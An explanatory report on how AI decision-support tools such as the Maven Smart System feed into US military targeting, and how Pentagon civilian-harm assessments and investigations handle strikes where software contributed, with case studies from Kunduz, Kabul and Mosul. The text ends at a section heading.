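# Investigating civilian harm when AI recommendations contributed to a military strike

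## Where AI enters a strike decision

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help choose what to attack. Software picks out vehicles and buildings in imagery, merges reports from many sensors onto one map, and ranks possible targets along with the weapons that could hit them. People still approve the strike. If a strike causes civilian harm, meaning death or injury to civilians or damage to civilian property, the military responsible may investigate. If software helped pick the target, the investigators have to establish what it contributed, which requires knowing where in the decision it was used.

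An AI recommendation is any output of an AI system that people use in deciding whether to strike, such as a detection, a match with a database entry, a ranking, a summary or a proposed target. It usually reaches them through a decision-support system, which is software that gathers and analyses information for a human decision and does not itself release a weapon. The term also covers uses other than targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to software that could plan ammunition resupply.

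### What the law requires

Any targeting process must comply with the law of war, whether or not it uses software. The duty of distinction allows attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of a house, which is a civilian object until the enemy turns it into a command post. If the target is military, proportionality still forbids the attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An armoured vehicle parked at a school is a military objective, but the commander must weigh the expected harm to the children against the advantage of destroying the vehicle, and the result should affect the choice of weapon. For both judgements, the duty of precautions requires attackers to take feasible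 steps to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the strike if the facts change.

These tests depend on the harm that a commander expected, or should have expected, before the strike, so a strike can kill many civilians without breaching the law. An AI recommendation matters legally in large part because it shapes that expectation.

### A planned strike

If intelligence staff suspect that a warehouse holds missiles and there is time to plan a strike on it, US doctrine treats it as a deliberate target and takes it through a six-phase cycle. The cycle begins with the commander's objectives, such as stopping missile attacks on shipping. In this phase, software does little beyond summarizing intelligence reports.

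AI adds far more in the next phase, target development. Analysts study the enemy's missile force as a system and look for the parts whose loss would hurt it most. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, flag trucks and launchers in footage that no analyst has had time to watch. Fusion software puts those detections on one map with radar returns and intercepted communications. A database match adds whatever the military already has on file about the site's coordinates, function and ownership.

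Two human checks follow. In vetting, the wider intelligence community tests whether the intelligence behind the target is sound. In validation, staff ask whether the target still matters and whether striking it would comply with the law of war, and they are supposed to keep asking until the strike happens or the target comes off the list. The warehouse then goes onto the joint target list, onto a restricted list that limits how forces may attack it, or onto the no-strike list, which includes places such as hospitals and religious sites. The no-strike list covers only known sites, so if nobody has recorded the clinic that moved into the warehouse last year, software that compares the target with the list will find no conflict. Finally, staff rank the remaining targets by priority, and software can propose that ranking too.

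Capabilities analysis, the third phase, pairs the target with a weapon. Staff estimate the probability of the damage they want and the likely collateral damage, and a decision-support system can rank the available aircraft and munitions. The commander then approves the priority list, and staff write the approved targets into an air tasking order, the schedule of air missions for a 24-hour period. An order usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. That time is a safeguard because it gives several people the chance to notice that something about the warehouse is wrong, but it may shrink. CSET argues that AI gives the US military an opportunity to revisit its decades-old 72-hour timeline.

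In the fifth phase, units recheck the coordinates, the fuzing and the collateral-damage concerns, and the crew normally holds the authority to release the weapon. AI could protect civilians directly at this stage. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organisation CNA, proposes alerts when people wander into the area around a target or when the scene has changed since staff made the collateral damage estimate. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

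In the last phase, assessment, the military judges whether the weapon had the intended effect and whether the target needs another strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the US military's software can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. An error in assessing one strike can therefore directly affect the choice of the next target. The assessment concerns military effect, so whether civilians died will be established only if someone asks that separately.

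### A target that appears suddenly

If a launcher drives out of the warehouse while aircraft are already overhead, staff use dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets found too late for the day's plan. These targets need not be mobile. A building can be a dynamic target, and staff can plan a strike on something that moves. The Air Force divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect the launcher, confirm what and where it is, and keep it in view. Staff in the operations centre choose a weapon and obtain approval, the crew strikes, and staff assess the result.

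The checks are the same in substance. In the "target" step, the staff have to review the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate collateral damage, match a weapon to the target and get permission. They may have minutes to do this, and the doctrine recommends running steps at the same time. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that crews may attack with whatever munition the nearest aircraft carries, and that planners give less thought to fuze settings and the direction of attack, which can raise the risk of collateral damage. Fast software helps a commander most when time is this short, which is also when the people reviewing its output have the least time to question it.

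Sudden targets made up close to a third of the targets US forces struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the number at more than 4,000 of 13,000 (DefenseScoop, 2026).

### The Maven Smart System

Israel has used AI targeting systems such as Gospel and Lavender for years, but the best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and data platform. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes two things now called Maven: the computer-vision models that recognise objects,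 and the Maven Smart System, which displays their detections alongside other data. The vision models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars.

In *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, described the platform to Democracy Now! as Google Earth for war. White dots on a map show coordinates, elevation, what stands there and whether it is friendly or hostile. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used a version in 2024 that drew on 179 data sources. When a vision model finds something in a drone or satellite feed, a yellow box appears around it. The user can select the detection, compare the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result on the same platform. Cameron Stanley,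 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those handovers were slow, but somebody looked at the target during each one, so using a single screen probably means people look at the target fewer times.

Language models came later. Anthropic's Claude filled this role in Maven until the Pentagon moved to replace it in 2026 after a contract dispute. Klare describes commanders using the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*) that Maven can also search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Summaries are probably the hardest of these outputs to check because a reader has to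 go back to the reports to find what was left out, whereas a yellow box appears on the image it labels.

US forces used Maven at full scale in the campaign against Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, or roughly 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed 800 on the last night before the ceasefire. These figures count targets struck and do not show how many began as an AI recommendation. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to reporters on how the system had performed.

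The effect of this speed on human review is disputed. CSIS holds that the platform quickens decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its own figures raise some doubt. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalls that before such software, staff spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest on collecting data. Three percent of 2,000 people's time is the equivalent of 60 full-time analysts, so even if Maven did away with all the data collection, 20 people would be doing the analysis that 60 did. Neither figure is strong evidence, since one is an offhand remark and the other comes from an exercise. But if they are roughly right, the software has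 taken over some of the judgement as well as the data collection, and the quality of the decision depends on how well it makes those judgements.

### Four ways to contribute to harm

An AI system can be used in a strike that kills civilians without contributing to the deaths. When it does contribute, both the fault and the remedy can lie in different places.

The model may misclassify what is in a good image. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented case in which a submarine's software examines a fishing boat. The classifier gives too much weight to the boat's harpoon, which raises its confidence that the vessel is military. The paper's design shows a warning when confidence is too low and a heatmap of the parts of the image that drove the label, so that an officer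 can spot the harpoon and discount it. According to Manson, early Maven models made cruder errors and could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, as experienced drone screeners could.

A model can also work as intended but use wrong data. The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may be such a case, since a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Fixing this kind of error requires correcting the database and finding other outdated entries, because retraining the model would not update the maps.

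People can also misread correct outputs. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi reports that the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat. Broad labels can contribute to this kind of error. The Pentagon had wanted software that could distinguish men, women and children, but Microsoft at one stage cut its Maven categories to "people" and "vehicles" because finer ones were too hard. Even a correct "person" label may give a commander no information about whether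 an attack is lawful. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such misreadings more likely.

Finally, the pace of work can leave nobody enough time to properly do the reviews that would have caught these errors, even if those reviews are still required. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. In the same article, Lewis traced many past civilian casualties to false assumptions that nobody challenged, and said AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that type of error. By contrast, Stanley said in a conference talk covered by Breaking Defense that humans and machines both make mistakes on their own, but that a good team of the two would drastically reduce them. The disagreement comes down to whether a military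 uses the time that software saves to check each target again or to work through more targets. The Iran figures suggest that a good deal of it went to more targets.

One strike can involve several of these at once. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes AI targeting as a series of different algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws. If a vision model mistakes a bus for a launcher, ranking software that works correctly would still put the bus near the top of the list, because it relies on the vision model's label. An investigator who tested only the ranking software would find nothing wrong with it.

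## How a civilian-harm investigation runs today

A US investigation of such a strike would follow DoD Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which binds the whole Department of Defense and sets out three levels of inquiry. An initial review checks whether US forces could have caused the reported harm. A civilian harm assessment, usually short, then decides whether it is more likely than not that they did. If that leaves important questions open, a commander can order a command-directed investigation, in which an appointed officer questions witnesses and writes findings.

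The short assessment is fairly recent. *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, explains that the military mainly used full administrative investigations before 2014. During the campaign against Islamic State, outside groups began reporting far more casualties, and the military wanted something quicker. Commands ran these quick assessments in their own ways for years. Congress required a department-wide policy in 2018, and in 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The plan also created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an Army-run office that trains staff, supports commands and collects lessons from past harm. Officials had already been drafting the instruction for several years, and they aligned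 it with the plan before issuing it in December 2023.

### From a report of harm to an assessment

US military units must report any sign that an operation may have killed or injured civilians, including signs they notice while checking a strike's military effect. Aid groups, journalists, local officials and members of the public can also send information, and each combatant command (a headquarters such as CENTCOM) must give them a way to do so online. A civilian harm assessment cell at the command receives these reports. The cell needs the date, time and place, some indication of casualties or damage, and some reason to think US forces were responsible. If any of this is missing, the cell is supposed to ask the source for it.

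In the initial review, staff compare the report of harm with the command's own log of operations. They must search a wide enough area and period to catch every strike that might match. If none does, they can recommend closing the case, so a gap in the log can end an inquiry before anyone has looked at the target. The reviewers can come from the same command but must not have been directly involved in the strike. A commander or a delegate approves the result.

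The assessment that follows applies the "more likely than not" test, which the instruction makes fairly easy to meet. An operation meets the test if there is reason to believe that it harmed civilians and no stronger reason to believe otherwise. Imagery is not required. Where the number of dead is uncertain, the cell gives a range or just the upper estimate. Meeting the test does not imply that anyone broke the law.

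Assessors are also supposed to record how the harm came about, and an AI recommendation's contribution might first come to light at this step. But they can conclude that a strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians without knowing why anyone chose the target, and published results suggest that they need to explain little. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025), covers three strikes in Yemen in April 2025. CENTCOM concluded that they killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It relied on US intelligence, imagery and open sources, and did not interview witnesses or visit the sites because the area was contested. Each entry describes an air strike on "a declared hostile force" but does not explain how staff selected the target. One of the three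 hit a migrant detention centre in Saada, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

The entries are careless in other ways. For Saada, the table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below it reverses the two figures. The report's totals add up only with the table's figures. The report also attributes the lack of interviews and visits to "the involved unit". If that means the unit that carried out the strikes, it seems to conflict with the rule that assessors must not have been directly involved.

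An assessment can be reopened years later. US Africa Command had accepted that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, the command re-examined the strike footage with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The new review was possible only because the command still had the video. An inquiry into software would need equivalent records.

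The instruction allows commands to assess a series of operations together when resources are short, and the Lieber Institute acknowledges that in large-scale combat a command could not assess every incident separately. This is reasonable, given the pace of the strikes on Iran. Combined assessments could help or hinder the investigation of AI's role. A model's repeated mistake would be easier to notice across 500 strikes than in one, but only if the assessors know which strikes began with an AI recommendation.

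### When a commander orders an investigation

A command-directed investigation can follow an assessment or replace it. The instruction suggests ordering one when an assessment did not or could not answer the questions, when there may have been misconduct that is not a matter for criminal investigators, or when the case is especially complex or significant. A strike in which software proposed the wrong building would probably qualify as complex. The investigating officer follows the relevant service's rules, such as Army Regulation 15-6, and can establish the facts, identify what contributed to the harm and recommend changes. The investigation should cover only civilian harm, so if a US soldier also died, for instance, a separate investigation would cover that death.

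If assessors find credible information that a crime caused the harm, they must stop their assessment, preserve the evidence and notify military criminal investigators. They report possible violations of the law of war up the chain of command. Commands also send lessons from investigations to the Center of Excellence, leaving out anything about individual accountability. This is a small step towards separating safety investigations from accountability investigations, but the same officer has usually gathered the evidence for both.

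Full investigations are uncommon. In 2025, Africa Command acted on six reports of harm and opened command investigations into two. In May 2026, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress that he knew of one active investigation arising from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran.

### Acknowledgement and payment

The commander decides whether and how to respond to the people harmed. The options include a private or public acknowledgement, condolences, money, medical care, repairs, clearing unexploded munitions and a memorial event. Commanders can respond before an assessment ends. The Associated Press' *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026) notes that the law does not require condolence payments and that paying is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Pentagon promised condolence payments after a 2021 drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten people,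 including seven children. It decided that payment was "not appropriate" for all three Yemen strikes and did not explain why.

Commands are also supposed to publish a report at least every quarter, listing new incidents, pending cases and results. The report must give the date, place, type and general purpose of each operation, whether it harmed civilians, and how many civilians it killed or injured. Commands don't have to publish the cause, so even if an assessment found that an AI recommendation contributed to deaths, the public might never learn of it.

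### What the rules ask about software

The instruction is much more specific about assessments than about investigations. For investigations, it requires the Army to lead the writing of a supplement shared by all the services, which must cover the points in the right-hand column below.

| | Civilian harm assessment | Command-directed investigation |
|---|---|---|
| People | Objective staff with no direct part in the strike. Cells need expertise in intelligence, weapons, civil-military relations and post-strike analysis, plus regional knowledge and access to a lawyer | The supplement must set qualifications for investigating officers |
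| Questions | Did the operation more likely than not harm civilians? How many were killed and injured, and how did it happen? | The supplement must set a minimum list of questions, and procedures for planning and conducting the inquiry, including from a distance |
| Sources | All reasonably available information, from the US military, other agencies and outsiders | The supplement must list types of source to consider, including non-US and open sources, interviews and site visits |
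| Records | Date, place and type of operation, targeting method, munition, target description, units and platforms, results, lessons, and action taken | Results go into the same data. The supplement must set rules for managing the investigation's own records |

The instruction does not mention artificial intelligence or software. It encourages the department to acquire tools that combine information from several sensors, and the Lieber Institute expected that this might lead the department to use AI to protect civilians. But the instruction does not direct assessors or investigating officers to ask whether such a tool helped to choose the target, and it does not require anyone in an assessment cell to understand machine learning. The required data record whether a target was deliberate or dynamic but not whether an AI recommendation was involved, so an analyst could not use them to compare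 strikes that began with a recommendation with those that did not.

The more detailed guidance does not appear to fill the gap. The 2022 action plan called for a standard list of questions for assessment cells, along with the sources they should consult. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Staff's own instruction, issued in July 2024, left the list out. The inspector general's account of the guidance issued on investigations does not mention the Army-led supplement, so it is unclear whether the services completed it.

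An officer can still ask about software, because causes are within the scope of an assessment and "all reasonably available information" would include the data held in Maven. But whether anyone asks will depend on the officer, and one who knows little about the system may accept a yellow box on a screen as a fact about the target.

### Israel, Britain and the United Nations

Israel separates fact-finding from legal decisions more clearly than the US does. In 2014 it created the General Staff's fact-finding assessment mechanism, whose teams come from outside the chain of command that carried out the operation. They report to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024, the mechanism took only days to conclude that officers had wrongly believed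 gunmen were in the convoy, and the army dismissed two of the officers. Other cases have taken years. Israel usually publishes short summaries rather than the underlying reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the teams examine what systems like Gospel or Lavender contributed.

Britain has acknowledged only one civilian death from its years of air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Airwars has long argued that this is partly because Britain requires stronger proof than the United States does. If the standard is that high, most cases will close before anyone investigates the cause.

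The United Nations Human Rights Council appoints independent experts to fact-finding missions. They interview survivors, study satellite images and verify videos, usually looking for "reasonable grounds to believe" that violations took place. They cannot force a government to hand over its records, and a government can refuse them entry, as Israel did with the commission that investigated the 2014 Gaza war. A mission can often identify a bomb from its fragments, but targeting software leaves nothing at the site, so the experts would have to rely on leaks, official statements or suspicious patterns across many strikes. They are more likely to be able to show that a building was a school than to find out why a military's database listed it as something else.

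### The American system since 2025

By February 2025 the US reforms were well advanced. The inspector general judged that the department had mostly completed six or seven of the action plan's 11 objectives (the main text and an appendix give different counts) and partly completed the rest. Most commands had set up assessment cells, but few had practised using them. Some problems predated the later cuts. Hiring was slow, and the senior committee running the plan did not assign offices to lead each action until December 2024.

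That month the committee met for the last time. In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the Center of Excellence or cutting it heavily. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and DoD Instruction 3000.17. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the commands and services did not wait for one. Staff left, some commands held back their new policies, and one official told the inspector general that their command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the department had not fully implemented any objective by the end of fiscal year 2025.

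The Intercept, which obtained the centre's unpublished annual report, reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, counted more than 160 specialists across the department at the end of 2024. In Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a CIVIC staff member estimates that about a tenth of the workforce remains.

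The Army also stopped paying for the data platform that was meant to hold every assessment and investigation in a standard form. The inspector general reports that testers had found the platform unusable, which limits the loss. But a shared database would have been the obvious place to record whether a strike involved an AI recommendation. Without one, each command keeps its own records, and an error that recurs in several regions is harder to spot.

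The effect on inquiries was visible in May 2026, when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Cooper whether CENTCOM had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran, and he said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on them, and that only the school in Minab matched a US strike. These were initial reviews at best. By comparison, CENTCOM still had 15 reported incidents from Yemen under assessment in February 2026, about nine months after that campaign ended. Some possible matches in the strike log may well take an hour to rule out, but it is hard to see how so few people could have gone back to the sources of nearly 40 reports for missing details in a weekend, as the instruction calls for.

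The military has also begun using AI in civilian-protection work. The Center of Excellence built a prototype assistant by loading its data into AskSage, the Army's general-purpose AI platform, and in an Army exercise the assistant cut the time needed to produce "civilian assessments" by 97 percent. The passages of the report that The Intercept quotes describe analysing, during operations, where civilians live and what they depend on, not investigating harm after a strike. The centre also used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of civilians in an area, and a defence official told The Intercept that it offered "a better layer of protection".

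That could well be true, but the 97 percent measures speed and comes with no figure for accuracy. If investigators come to use these tools, an assistant that draws on the same out-of-date entry as the targeting software would confirm the mistake, and an officer might take that as independent evidence.

The annual casualty report, which reached Congress in August 2026, included the 153 deaths in Yemen. For 2024 the Pentagon had counted two civilians killed and two injured worldwide, as Singh and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters. Outside estimates for the 2025 Yemen campaign are higher than 153. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths, and Brown University's Costs of War Project, covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), counted 208 during President Trump's second term. The figures may be consistent, because the official total covers three incidents and the 15 still open could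 account for the difference. In a sense the report is evidence that the system still works, since CENTCOM, with a shrinking staff, acknowledged what had been, until Minab, the deadliest US strikes on civilians in decades. But it did so more than a year later and published no cause for any of them.

### The Pentagon's case and its critics'

The Pentagon denies that it is breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department had met one legal requirement by naming a senior official for civilian casualties, and another by keeping full-time staff at the Center of Excellence. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and thought it prudent that the centre and the policy reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". The Joint Staff argued that the department complies with federal law and disputed several of the inspector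 general's findings, including the criticism of the steering committee. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, told Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, that the department was reviewing the programme in light of changing needs and available resources, and that it remained committed to minimizing civilian harm.

The inspector general rejected Colby's reading of the law, and seems to be right. One statute requires the senior official to develop a policy and oversee compliance with it, and the other gives the centre a list of tasks, so an appointment and a small staff cannot be enough on their own. The inspector general formally concluded only that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. A Just Security article by a CIVIC writer goes further and treats the violation as established.

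Critics also dispute that the cuts save anything worthwhile. Officials in the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that losing these staff and funds raises the risk to US troops and missions as well as to civilians, partly because hitting the wrong target wastes munitions. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessment work until the department pushed him out, told The Intercept that the centre survives mainly so that officials can claim to be following the law. He is not a neutral witness, but a serving defence official agreed with him. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected in his office's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* that the annual report was months late and that Congress still had no account of the Minab strike.

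Congress set aside $11.6 million for the work in fiscal 2026, according to CIVIC, compared with the $72.8 million the department once estimated it would need to carry out the action plan. The 2027 budget request appears to contain no dedicated money. Colby gave 31 December 2026 as the completion date for the review of the department's civilian-harm policy. No decision had been made on the Army's proposal to scrap DoD Instruction 3000.17 when the inspector general reported.

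## Where investigations fail

Most of what outsiders know about how US inquiries fail comes from three studies published between 2020 and 2022. All three cover strikes from before the 2023 instruction, and they helped shape the reforms. RAND, which produced the last of them, recommended a centre of excellence before the Pentagon created one. The department has since dropped much of that reform work, so the older findings are probably a fair guide to how an inquiry into an AI-assisted strike would fail today.

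### Three studies

*In Search of Answers*, a 2020 report by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, covers 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. These were full investigations, the most thorough kind the military carries out, yet investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent of them and visited the site in 16 percent. When investigators did neither, they rarely explained why, and commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway, according to Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*.

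Azmat Khan of The New York Times used Freedom of Information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of the military's shorter assessments, out of at least 2,866 covering air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Her 2021 series, available on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, reports that the military found 216 of the claims credible. In the 1,311 cases, assessors visited the site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice. No record contained a finding of wrongdoing. Reporters visited the sites of 60 cases the military had found credible and about three dozen it had rejected or not yet assessed. Where no journalist or aid group had already investigated on the ground, they found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. That ratio comes from the 35 credible cases in which they could find the exact impact point and survivors,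 so it may not hold for the whole campaign.

*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) found that commands often put junior staff with no formal training in charge of assessments, and that they demanded stronger proof of harm than their own rules required. The RAND team had the best access. They collected more than 3,000 assessments and related records, read a random sample, and interviewed more than 80 officials, officers and aid workers. Congress ordered the study and the Pentagon paid for it, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as hostile.

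The studies are not fully independent. Larry Lewis, the former adviser who told *Newsweek* that militaries rarely ask for protective features, co-authored the RAND study and is one of Khan's main sources. But the Columbia and *Times* figures agree, and both come from the military's own files.

Israel publishes too little for a study of this kind, so Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, counted reported outcomes instead. It found 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the army said it had investigated, or would investigate, harm to civilians or wrongdoing in Gaza or the West Bank. In 46 of them, the army had either closed the case without finding fault (seven cases) or announced no result (39 cases).

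### Kunduz, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The military first said it had struck individuals threatening its forces and might have caused collateral damage to a nearby medical facility. Two days later Gen. John Campbell, the commander in Afghanistan, said that Afghan troops under fire had requested the strike. Médecins Sans Frontières replied that it had given the military the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and that the aircraft had hit the main building repeatedly. Campbell then told the Senate that US forces had decided to strike and had hit the hospital by mistake.

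The inquiry, which the military released with redactions in April 2016, found that the crew meant to hit an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres away. The aircraft had taken off early, without the no-strike list on board. When the crew entered the coordinates, the targeting system pointed to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that fitted the verbal description. The system later lined up with the correct building, but by then the crew were relying on the description. Just before firing, they sent their headquarters the hospital's coordinates, but nobody there noticed that they were on the no-strike list. The military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

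This is as good a reconstruction of one night as US inquiries produce. But McNerney and colleagues criticise it for ignoring earlier incidents, which would have shown that many of the causes were chronic. The case also shows that automation bias isn't always the problem, since in Kunduz the machine's output was eventually correct and the crew ignored it.

### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US drones followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours and then destroyed it with a Hellfire missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Officials announced they had stopped a car bomb and cited a large second explosion as proof. Gen. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike righteous. Officials also said there were "no indications" of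 civilian casualties, although analysts had reported possible ones within minutes of the strike, according to Common Dreams.

The New York Times traced Ahmadi's day and showed that his movements were those of an aid worker. On 17 September Gen. Frank McKenzie, the head of CENTCOM, called the strike a tragic mistake that killed as many as ten civilians, seven of them children. The second explosion was most likely a propane tank behind the car. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the command opened its investigation after the Times published its findings, but in the briefing transcript released by U.S. Central Command (2021), McKenzie says that he ordered it within 24 hours of the strike and that the command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after it. Even by his account, senior officials kept defending the strike in public during the inquiry.

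CENTCOM released 66 redacted pages of that inquiry in 2023 after the Times sued. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes the inquiry as never completed. The defence secretary had already ordered a new review from Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who started again from the evidence and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. The summary of his review, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs) and poor communication, and reports no violation of law. The Pentagon later decided not to punish anyone.

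Said gave reporters more detail than the summary does. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he says that Ahmadi's handover of a computer bag alarmed analysts because the airport bomber had used one. A careful look at the video shows a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound but that analysts had tied it to the wrong house and car. McKenzie still maintained that the first compound the car visited belonged to Islamic State's Afghan branch. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the full report is classified. The answer matters because, if Said is right, the failure was matching an intelligence report to the wrong object on a screen, a task for which militaries now use software.

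### Claims rejected because the military has no record

Readers can often spot an inquiry's weaknesses in its finished report. In the files Khan obtained, the military rejected more than half of the claims it judged non-credible because its records showed no matching strike, or showed too many for a vague claim to be tied to one. It closed about another quarter because they lacked basic details such as a location. Both reasons can be legitimate, but the logs were often incomplete or wrong, and the coalition often knew it. Some units typed their strikes in by hand. After a report of a strike on a funeral in Mosul, an officer searched the log for strikes around the nearest cemetery and closed the case. The bomb had hit mourners outside the family's house, and the Times counted 11 dead.

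Limited video can also lead assessors to reject valid reports of civilian harm. In January 2017 a planned strike on an Islamic State headquarters in Mosul's Zerai neighbourhood killed 16 civilians. Assessors watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no civilian casualties and rejected the claim. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the deaths until 2020. Aerial video does not reliably show people under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which battle damage assessments from air video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. They also describe a March 2017 strike on a school near Raqqa that the military had judged to be full of fighters. The military dismissed reports of civilian deaths until Human Rights Watch interviewed victims' relatives.

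A finding of "no evidence of civilian casualties" is a warning sign when it comes without details of which logs the staff searched, what area and period they covered, or how many minutes of video they watched. One special operations unit rejected a claim of up to nine deaths near Raqqa in a single paragraph of this kind. If the log omits the strike, nobody will get as far as asking whether an AI recommendation led to it.

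### No visit and no witnesses

In March 2017 a US aircraft dropped one bomb on two snipers in the al-Jadida district of Mosul, and more than 100 civilians died. The military sent a team of 12, who spent several weeks investigating. They found that the bomb had set off explosives stored in the building and that families had been sheltering on the lower floors, which neither the Americans nor the Iraqi troops nearby had known. Military records alone would not have revealed this. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) contrasts this investigation with the usual practice. Inkstick's *The US Undercounts Civilian Deaths Again* says systematic interviews with victims and witnesses ended in 2014, along with NATO's combat mission in Afghanistan.

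If a report's list of sources contains only video, intelligence and military personnel, the investigators did not interview civilian witnesses or visit the site. A good report at least explains why and describes what the investigators tried instead. Some investigators in the Columbia sample asked witnesses to travel to a safer place or had local partners photograph the damage.

Witnesses can establish what was at the site, even though they can't tell an investigator what the software displayed. Without knowing what was there, nobody can determine whether the software was wrong.

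### Reviewers who share the strike team's assumptions

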